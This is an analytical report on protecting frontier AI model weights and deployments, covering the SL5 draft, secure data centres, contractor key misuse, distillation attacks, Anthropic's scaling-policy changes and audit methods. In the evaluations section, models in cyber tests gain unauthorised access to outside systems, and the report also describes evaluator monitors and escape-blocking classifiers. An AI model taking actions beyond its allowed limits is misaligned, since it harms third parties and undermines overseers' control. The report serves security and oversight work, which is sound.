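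Commercial chips don't yet meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the host's main processor, and commercial suppliers don't design against physical attacks.

Even if all the code is signed, an attacker who controls the order in which it runs could still steal the weights. Suppose a company approves one operation that copies a block of memory and another that prepares data for export. Each is harmless in its normal place, but an attacker could combine them to send out the weights. To prevent this, the chip could accept only approved sequences, an approach researchers explored in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the company could merge several operations into a single program and verify that it leaks nothing. This wouldn't require help from the chip maker, but it would make the software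 more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either method is practical for training and research.

### Staff and suppliers

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives. All employees complete a background form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

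Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. At least one person at that level must also take part in any operation on the weights that needs two people's approval. Since hardware in large data centres fails every day, a company would need either many repair staff at SenL-5 or many escorts.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest practical private version of a government clearance system, but doubt that it is strong enough. Companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or a new law to vet people well enough to guard against the most capable states. Requiring two people for sensitive actions partly compensates, although a state with years to prepare might recruit both. The draft also leaves open how to screen foreign employees and how much monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois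 privacy laws.

The company inspects critical hardware parts for signs of tampering, checks for counterfeits, and tests a sample of accelerators to make sure their security features work. The draft treats incoming data like hardware from an unknown supplier, because an attacker could plant text or code that corrupts a model during training or tricks it later. All outside data stays in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review anything the screening flags.

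Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening cannot stop sophisticated attackers and ask companies to fund research into better methods. A company could therefore meet the screening requirement and still be exposed to the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop.

### Why the slowest work comes first

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so version 0.1 starts with items that take a long time to build, such as secure buildings and chips. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design for manufacture, so a company that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation of chips.

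The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that achieving SL5 is urgent because, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research first.

Many of the unanswered questions concern the items that take a long time to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding a rack needs, or whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building. They also don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. A company that builds before these questions are answered may build to the wrong specification, but it may miss the date if it waits.

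Some preparations take little enough money and effort to avoid this dilemma. The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, written for a chief information security officer, proposes laying extra network cables now and leaving them unused. It also suggests recording, with employees' consent, which websites they rely on, so the company knows what an isolated network would have to replace. Neither step slows anyone's work, and both remain useful if the standard changes.

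The Task Force has also kept working on the draft's building requirements. NIST's July agenda lists a talk on AI705 by Luis Cosio of the Task Force. AI705 is an overlay that adapts the intelligence community's construction rules to AI data centres.

### Hardening a data centre or building a different one

The SL5 draft keeps the general structure of an AI company's computing. Researchers still develop and train new models, but controls restrict how they do it. Comer and Young (2026) argue for a different approach in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started with the losses a state attack could cause, removed every process and feature the data centre could do without, and then worked out how to constrain the rest.

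| | SL5 draft | Comer and Young's design |
|---|---|---|
| Software | New code after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Network | No outside connections, but links between sites | None |
| Hardware | Accelerators with added security features | Custom and special-purpose |
| People | Vetted staff in pairs, escorts for others | As few on site as possible |
| Availability | A security objective | Intermittent, with delays accepted |

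They reason that every feature is something to defend. For example, if the software never changes, the company doesn't need a secure way to update it every week. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose centre "has limited upside". They base this on their experience of a design exercise, and don't compare how well the two kinds of data centre withstand an attack.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies similar principles to a facility that only runs finished models. Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, so a diode that carries requests in cannot carry weights out. The design also relies on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple components, which is another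 reason to leave out features.

RAND says companies can build these centres today with proven technologies and that they would meet SL5, which it called "currently not possible" in 2024. The difference is at least partly due to the new design's narrower purpose, as it gives up most connectivity and the freedom to change software. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not as a general replacement for commercial data centres. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so no working example has yet confirmed that the centres are feasible.

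An inference centre also protects a model only after it arrives. The company has to train the model somewhere else, and if the training site keeps a copy under SL2 protection, a thief can steal that copy instead.

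## Securing deployments as well as stored weights

A company has to let other people use a model to earn money from it or to test it. Someone who gains that access improperly can use the model without stealing its weights.

### From the training cluster to the customer

An attacker may target a model's weights, the credentials that give access to it, its outputs, or its integrity (that it still behaves as its developer intended).

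| Stage | What an attacker could steal or alter |
|---|---|
| Training cluster | Weights and checkpoints; the data and code that shape the model's behaviour |
| Inference servers | Weights in use; customers' requests and the model's answers |
| Cloud partners | Weights on another company's hardware; administrators' credentials |
| Contractors | Keys to the model; its answers; the feedback that trains it |
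| Outside evaluators | Keys to versions with fewer safeguards |
| Customers | Keys to the model; its answers in bulk |

An attacker who can't copy the weights from the training cluster may still be able to change the finished model by tampering with the training data. On inference servers, the company has to protect the weights while the model is running. Confidential computing is one way to do this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, ranked it fourth among the most important work in AI security. RAND's secure inference centres also protect this stage.

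When a model runs in a cloud partner's data centre, the developer doesn't own the building or employ the technicians. Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment. A stated security level can also be unclear about whether it covers the partner's staff, as Anthropic's was.

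Data-labelling vendors hire contractors to write and rate answers that the developer uses in training. These contractors need access to the model, and their ratings influence it. Outside evaluators often need a version with some safeguards switched off, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers would also hide the model's ability to give them.

Customers usually reach a model with an API key, a secret string that their software sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use it. Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's own systems, and according to rud.is, Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Anthropic therefore plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, though some customers want it to keep none.

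An attacker who obtains a valid API key can use a company's model even if the company meets RAND's SL3 and strictly limits egress of the weights. The controls on the weights can all work as intended without preventing this, because the attacker only sends questions and receives answers. The weights don't move, so the egress limit doesn't trigger.

Stolen access is usually less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can cancel a key. But the developer's filters and logs protect only the access routes where they run.

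### Contractors with a key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, and had used models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which the company had not released to the general public.

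Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights, reached no customer data and did not breach the company's core networks.

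Once Anthropic knew about the route, it cut off access within 90 minutes. That speed is little evidence of how well it can detect such a route, since the warning came from outside after the route had been open for weeks.

The boundary around the vendors' environment failed. rud.is notes that the access ran through that environment, not the production API, and lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its weights. These include limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access to the weights. Neither would stop someone with a working key from querying the model, so an assessor could have found both working properly while the contractors were using it.

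The key also gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters, called classifiers, that check its inputs or outputs to block help with biological weapons. An outsider normally has to steal the weights to avoid such filters, but here the developer's own servers delivered the unfiltered model.

The same human feedback platforms had a larger failure from May 2025 to April 2026, when these classifiers did not run on any of their traffic, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

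Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts for harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reasonable evidence that the gap did little harm, although staff read very few transcripts that the model had not flagged.

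Anthropic's previous Risk Report, in February, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its February estimate of the biological and chemical risk from "very low" to "low". An assessor for a rating scheme who had checked only what was in that report would have missed both problems.

PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* relays a Bloomberg report of 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. This may or may not be the same case as the unauthorised use described above, and neither The Next Web nor rud.is connects the two.

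### Evaluations with an open door

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as such tests require. The outside organisation that ran the test environment had mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

The failure was in the isolation of that environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on this one layer and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. The earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months, as Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a letter to the company. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

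Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. If so, a high security rating for its weights would have remained accurate, because nobody was attacking Anthropic. Instead, a test of its models harmed other organisations, and RAND's classes of attacker do not cover that kind of harm.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new rules:

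- The test environment has no internet access by default and connects only to the model's API.
- API keys stay outside the environment.
- The evaluator checks the configuration before every evaluation and has the model look for ways out under close supervision.
- The instructions state which systems and actions are off limits.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes beyond those limits.

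Anthropic also built a classifier for its own tests that blocks escape attempts before they run. An escape now requires several layers to fail together, which is an improvement on trusting one setting. However, Anthropic describes commitments by evaluators and does not mention an independent check that they keep them.

Isolation also can't cover every test. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, a model took unauthorised actions after evaluators deliberately gave it internet access. For tests like this, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

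### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. It has ordinary uses, such as producing a smaller and cheaper version of one's own model. Anthropic's definition of a "distillation attack", quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, is narrower. It covers getting around controls such as regional restrictions to collect a model's outputs systematically and without authorisation, in order to train a separate model.

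According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the student model's performance depends partly on how many of the teacher's answers it learns from and how much computing power its developer has. Answers that show the teacher's reasoning step by step are the most valuable. The student may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, which is also the main worry about stolen weights.

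Weight security doesn't prevent distillation attacks, because the attacker collects text that the company delivers on purpose. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and measurably improves the model trained on them at high-risk tasks. At 5,000 tokens per transcript and four bytes per token, 10,000 transcripts would take up 200 megabytes. Transferring them at 1 megabit per second would take about 27 minutes, compared with 93 days for a one-terabyte model.

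The best-documented model extraction cases of 2026 come from the companies whose models were targeted. In February, Anthropic attributed three campaigns to Chinese AI companies. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one network of intermediaries ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers to avoid detection. Anthropic detected a campaign by one of the companies, MiniMax, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*. A few weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, Google disclosed that it had disrupted attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning that used more than 100,000 prompts.

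Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, the technical details of requests, signs of shared infrastructure and reports from other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Outsiders can't inspect most of this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. The figures measure how much model output the campaigns collected, which doesn't show how much a student model learned from it.

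Companies can make it harder to collect a model's answers for training by verifying accounts and looking for unusual patterns. Anthropic looked for high volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus on a few abilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Companies can also make each answer less useful for training. Anthropic, for example, shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original. For its model Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to paraphrase much of the text between the steps of a task.

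Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on transcripts from real use. Those models gained clearly less in programming and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The defences also leave honest customers seeing less of how the model reached its answer.

As legitimate access to a model becomes harder to abuse for distillation, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive, a trend Anthropic expects, according to rud.is. A company that improves its defences against distillation may therefore need a higher security level for its weights.

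### What deployment standards ask for

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) contains the most detailed public requirements for the computers that host AI models. It covers platforms in data centres and at smaller sites closer to users, which several customers, or tenants, may share. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

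| Area | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant isolation | No tenant can reach another's content or use its share of an accelerator | Separation in hardware instead of software |
| Key management | Nothing specific to tenants' encryption keys | Each tenant manages its own keys |
| Logging | Logs record events involving models and data, and only authorised people can read them | Nobody can alter an entry after the system records it |
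| Model storage | Models stay confidential in storage and in transit | Only designated accelerators can decrypt them |
| Model stealing | Nothing | The platform detects attempts |

A platform could therefore comply without trying to detect distillation. It could also comply while keeping logs that an intruder might rewrite, although the recommendations advise against this.

The specification would have done little about either of Anthropic's incidents. It requires platforms to admit only authenticated and authorised users, but it is written for designers of computing platforms and doesn't cover how an AI company should supervise a labelling vendor or how an evaluator should isolate a test. Its requirements for tenants matter most where a developer rents shared servers from a cloud partner.

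TS 104 033 has no levels. ETSI (2026) calls it a "baseline", and it distinguishes only between requirements and recommendations. It also reuses provisions from ETSI's standard for internet-connected consumer devices. A related ETSI specification for AI models and systems has 13 principles, which UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* describes as covering five phases from design to end of life. These phases divide the work by when it is done rather than by strength of protection.

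Anthropic's rules for evaluators have no levels either, and apply in full to any partner that runs cyber evaluations in its own test environment. Anthropic's internal policy does grade deployments. A May 2025 Anthropic report set out two standards at each of two AI Safety Levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3: a Deployment Standard covering misuse of the model and a Security Standard covering theft of its weights. This is a precedent for rating deployment and weight security separately, although Anthropic sets both grades for itself.

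### One rating or two

A single tier can't describe both weight security and deployment security, as two of Anthropic's models show. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, according to rud.is, but Fable 5 has broader filters and is generally available, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anyone who stole one model's weights would also have the other's, so both need the same weight security. Their deployments differ in who can use the model and what it will refuse.

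A single tier would be easier for customers and insurers to use, and many controls, such as careful credential management, protect both weights and deployments. A company could also avoid overstating its security by publishing the lower of its two grades, but a low grade would not tell customers whether the problem was weak storage or a careless vendor, which call for different remedies. An average would be worse, because strong protection for the weights does nothing to stop a contractor with a key.

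Weights and deployments need separate ratings, each with a stated scope. A weight rating should cover every usable copy, including checkpoints and copies on cloud partners' servers, and should reflect the least protected one. A deployment rating should list every route to the model: the public API, internal use, labelling vendors and outside evaluators. Each route may need its own grade, because filters that work on one may be switched off on another.

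RAND's scale can supply the security rating for weights, but deployments have no comparable shared scale. Creating one would take more than adding levels to TS 104 033. It would also require deciding how to grade protection against customers who misuse access they have paid for, and against harm a model causes to outsiders when nobody has attacked its developer.

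## Deciding which model needs which level

Strong security is expensive, so a company needs a way to decide which models require it. Under an if-then rule, once tests show that a model has reached a set capability threshold, the company must have a specified security level in place before a stated step, such as releasing the model or training a more capable one.

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 as the first public commitment of this kind. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times and given reasons for many of the changes. The revisions show how an if-then rule changes as models approach its thresholds.

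### From a test result to a requirement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Quick tests show whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic examined in full. One trigger is a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The other is six months of improvements made after training.
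2. If the model qualifies, Anthropic examines it in full, ideally within about a month. Staff work out how someone could cause a catastrophe with it, and test a version without safety training because a thief could remove that training.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold.
4. If Anthropic can't show that it is, the company must act as though the model has crossed the threshold. It moves to the higher standard and checks that the model doesn't need a higher one still.

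If the company is unsure which level a model needs, it applies more protection. The same two people also decide whether the new protection is good enough. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

If the protection is late, Version 2.2 lets Anthropic use a temporary substitute that gives the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute is adequate, Anthropic must delete the weights. It must also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard is in place.

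The pause matters because security must be in place earlier than most other safeguards. Developers don't need to filter a model's answers until customers start using it, but a thief can copy a checkpoint during training. A rule that applied only at release would leave the weights exposed for months.

### Matching the level to the thief

A model's capability threshold helps determine its security level because different models are useful to different thieves. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Such a model would be valuable to a terrorist group, but much less useful to a state with its own weapons scientists.

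ASL-3 covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad techniques to attack many targets at once. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm.

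This reasoning considers only what the thief would do with the model. A state could steal a model to save its own AI companies the cost of training one, and might then guard it badly. A second thief could then steal the model from that state without getting past Anthropic's defences.

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Earlier versions specified more individual controls, but Anthropic switched to setting an outcome in October 2024 so that it could adapt its safeguards more easily. The standard still names areas that need attention, such as access controls and suppliers. Anthropic expects to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work.

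### Which insiders count

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Its only listed change concerned insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones.

"Sophisticated" here means anyone who has "persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that process the weights, whatever their skill. The standard still covers attempted theft by a receptionist, but not by an engineer who works with the model every day.

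The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees didn't significantly affect the risk. The other threat that called for ASL-3 was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

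The first reason is weaker than it looks, because having few people who could leak the weights makes a leak less likely but no less harmful. If one engineer posts them online, everyone gets an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic can also fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't recall published weights.

Despite the exclusion, Anthropic's ASL-3 measures included two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing bandwidth, which constrain insiders as well as hackers. But a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders.

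### From requirement to recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, changed the rule more deeply. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The table compares the May 2025 requirements with the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. The thresholds in the two versions are similar but not identical.

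| What the model can do | Required in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 | Recommended to the industry in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams develop new kinds of these weapons | ASL-4 expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly RAND SL4 |
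| Dramatically accelerate AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research and monitoring of all critical AI development | Roughly RAND SL4, and protection against insiders with the highest access |

Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 in detail, but version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy stated that the ASL-4 security standard would protect against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic used to require this protection for a model that dramatically accelerates AI research. It now only recommends it, and its own plan for such a model does not specify a security level.

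The recommended level also depends on political agreements. Anthropic would base it on the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". If rival states joined a trustworthy agreement, companies would no longer need to treat those states as threats to model weights, and the same model could need less security.

Version 3.0 also stopped defining future levels as lists of controls, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". A developer should instead make a strong argument that specified attackers can't use its models to cause a catastrophe. This allows for new methods of defence, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. Fixed levels were supposed to reduce such disagreement.

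### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest levels alone. It could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

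To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic quoted RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". This only weakly supports the change, because Anthropic recommends SL4, which RAND did not describe as impossible.

Critics object mainly to the loss of a firm promise to stop. The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One critic, Nathan Calvin, said the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing decisions that had hurt the company, including a delay to its model Mythos. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but they don't restore its commitment to pause.

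Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model have contained catastrophic risk and its own protection is worse than theirs.

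Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic thought this situation likely enough to rewrite its policy for it. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may still choose to pause, but an outsider can't predict from the policy whether it will.

### Thresholds that tests can't settle

An if-then rule works only if someone can tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, for example in biology. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, because answering questions about a pathogen is different from producing one. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous,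 and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model needed that level. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 and reserved the right to return to the weaker ASL-2 if further testing showed it was enough.

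The rule worked as intended, but the circumstances were favourable. Anthropic had started preparing ASL-3 before the result was due, and it later judged the cost to the company reasonable. Acting on suspicion is much harder when the next level requires new buildings or chips, because the company must then spend heavily or stop work based on a test that everyone agrees is inconclusive.

Evidence about AI research is even harder to interpret. The relevant threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, so one obvious source of evidence is a survey of the people doing that work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like those behind the report. METR also thought Anthropic's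 argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate the research before it could automate it completely.

SiliconANGLE reported that by August Anthropic still believed it was below the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment". The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

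The measurement is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much, but under a sharp threshold the two results carry different obligations.

### Moving the threshold

A company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. Anthropic has changed the one for AI research several times:

- **May 2025:** a model can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".
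- **February 2026:** a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one.
- **July 2026:** models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly related to automation.

The July version gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

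Anthropic compares the pace of progress with two baselines: what it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Because of this last condition, AI could double the pace without crossing the threshold if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace and AI tools kept it constant. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize".

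A reader could see this as honest clarification or as a company giving itself more room just before a difficult decision. thezvi expects AI companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model has crossed it if the model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He would rather they honoured the threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, since a commitment has little force if a company keeps it only when it already agrees.

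The July version also lets Anthropic count the threshold as met based on what it expects, which makes the threshold easier to cross. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had determined the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models". A company trying to avoid the threshold could have waited for measurements. However, METR noted that Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't fully assess the basis for the decision.

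The change in the consequences of meeting the threshold matters more than the change in wording. By the time Anthropic declared the threshold met, security against state-level attackers was no longer required, and the company was still "evaluating the implications".

### Months of warning, years of building

Even a clear threshold is of little use if the warning comes too late. RAND estimated in 2024 that the critical measures for SL5 might take five years, but Anthropic gave much less warning. It wrote in its prospectus of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI research, and the declaration followed eight days later. In the same filing, the company acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

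One remedy is a buffer, which triggers preparations while models are well below the threshold. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The table shows how much time different buffers would give, using illustrative growth rates from Anthropic's worked example.

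| Buffer in effective compute | Warning if growth is 9 times a year | Warning if growth is 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 59,000 times | 5 years | 2.5 years |

A buffer of several months is enough to tighten access to the weights or hire more security staff. To get five years' warning at the slower rate, a company would have to start preparing when its models had about 1/59,000 of the threshold's effective compute. No test could reliably identify that point. Faster progress, which the threshold for AI research is meant to detect, also shortens the warning.

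A company that can't predict the threshold years ahead must either build stronger security before it knows it needs it or be prepared to wait. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

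Six weeks is enough time to move staff and reorganise access, but not to design a chip or construct a shielded building, so a delay of this length can't substitute for starting early. Outsiders also can't tell whether the delay achieved its purpose. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to proceed. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

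Anthropic's policy suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding requirements, may be sensible. Early thresholds could trigger the work that takes longest. A modest result might oblige a company to order secure buildings and agree on chip features with suppliers, while a later result would determine whether the company moves the weights into those buildings. A false alarm at the first stage would cost money but wouldn't require the company to stop training.

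## Checking whether a claimed level is real

An AI company that follows its own policy writes the requirement, builds the protection and decides whether it is good enough. Customers, insurers and governments may want more evidence than the company's word. Gekker and colleagues found that AI security standards had multiplied, but that organisations and regulators still lacked practical ways to verify compliance. They call for new assessment methods and stricter attack exercises. They disclose that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells such services.

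The table lists seven ways of checking, roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The later methods don't replace the earlier ones, because a chip, for example, can't confirm that a company vets its staff.

| Method | What the assessor works from | How someone could fake a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company's own judgement | The company exaggerates or deceives itself |
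| Document audit | Policies, network diagrams, staff records | Managers write rules that nobody follows |
| Sampling of live controls | Selected accounts, servers, logs and doors | The company leaves awkward systems off the list or tidies up before the visit |
| Attack exercise | Hired testers' attempts to break in | The company restricts the testers, or the testers go easy on a client |
| Continuous monitoring | Settings and logs that software collects every hour or day | An administrator or intruder alters the data at its source |
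| Hardware attestation | Signed evidence from chips | An attacker extracts a chip's signing key |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, documents and conversations with staff | The company withholds material or controls what the evaluators publish |

### The company's word, its documents and a sample

Ruiloba Portilla (2025) writes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that rules and voluntary commitments for AI still depend heavily on self-reporting. A self-assessment costs little, and the company knows its systems better than anyone else does. It is most useful when it is precise enough for someone to prove it wrong later. "We meet SL3" is too vague for that. A better claim would be "Since 1 March, every copy of this model's weights, including checkpoints, has been behind a hardware-enforced egress limit," which specifies a date, a scope and a control.

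In a document audit, an outsider reads the company's policies and records. This can show that the company has designed a control and made someone responsible for it. But if a policy says two people must approve access to the weights, the auditor can't tell whether one of them approves every request without reviewing it.

Audits of cloud companies already distinguish between a control's design and its operation. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A customer who hears only that a supplier "has SOC 2" doesn't know which type.

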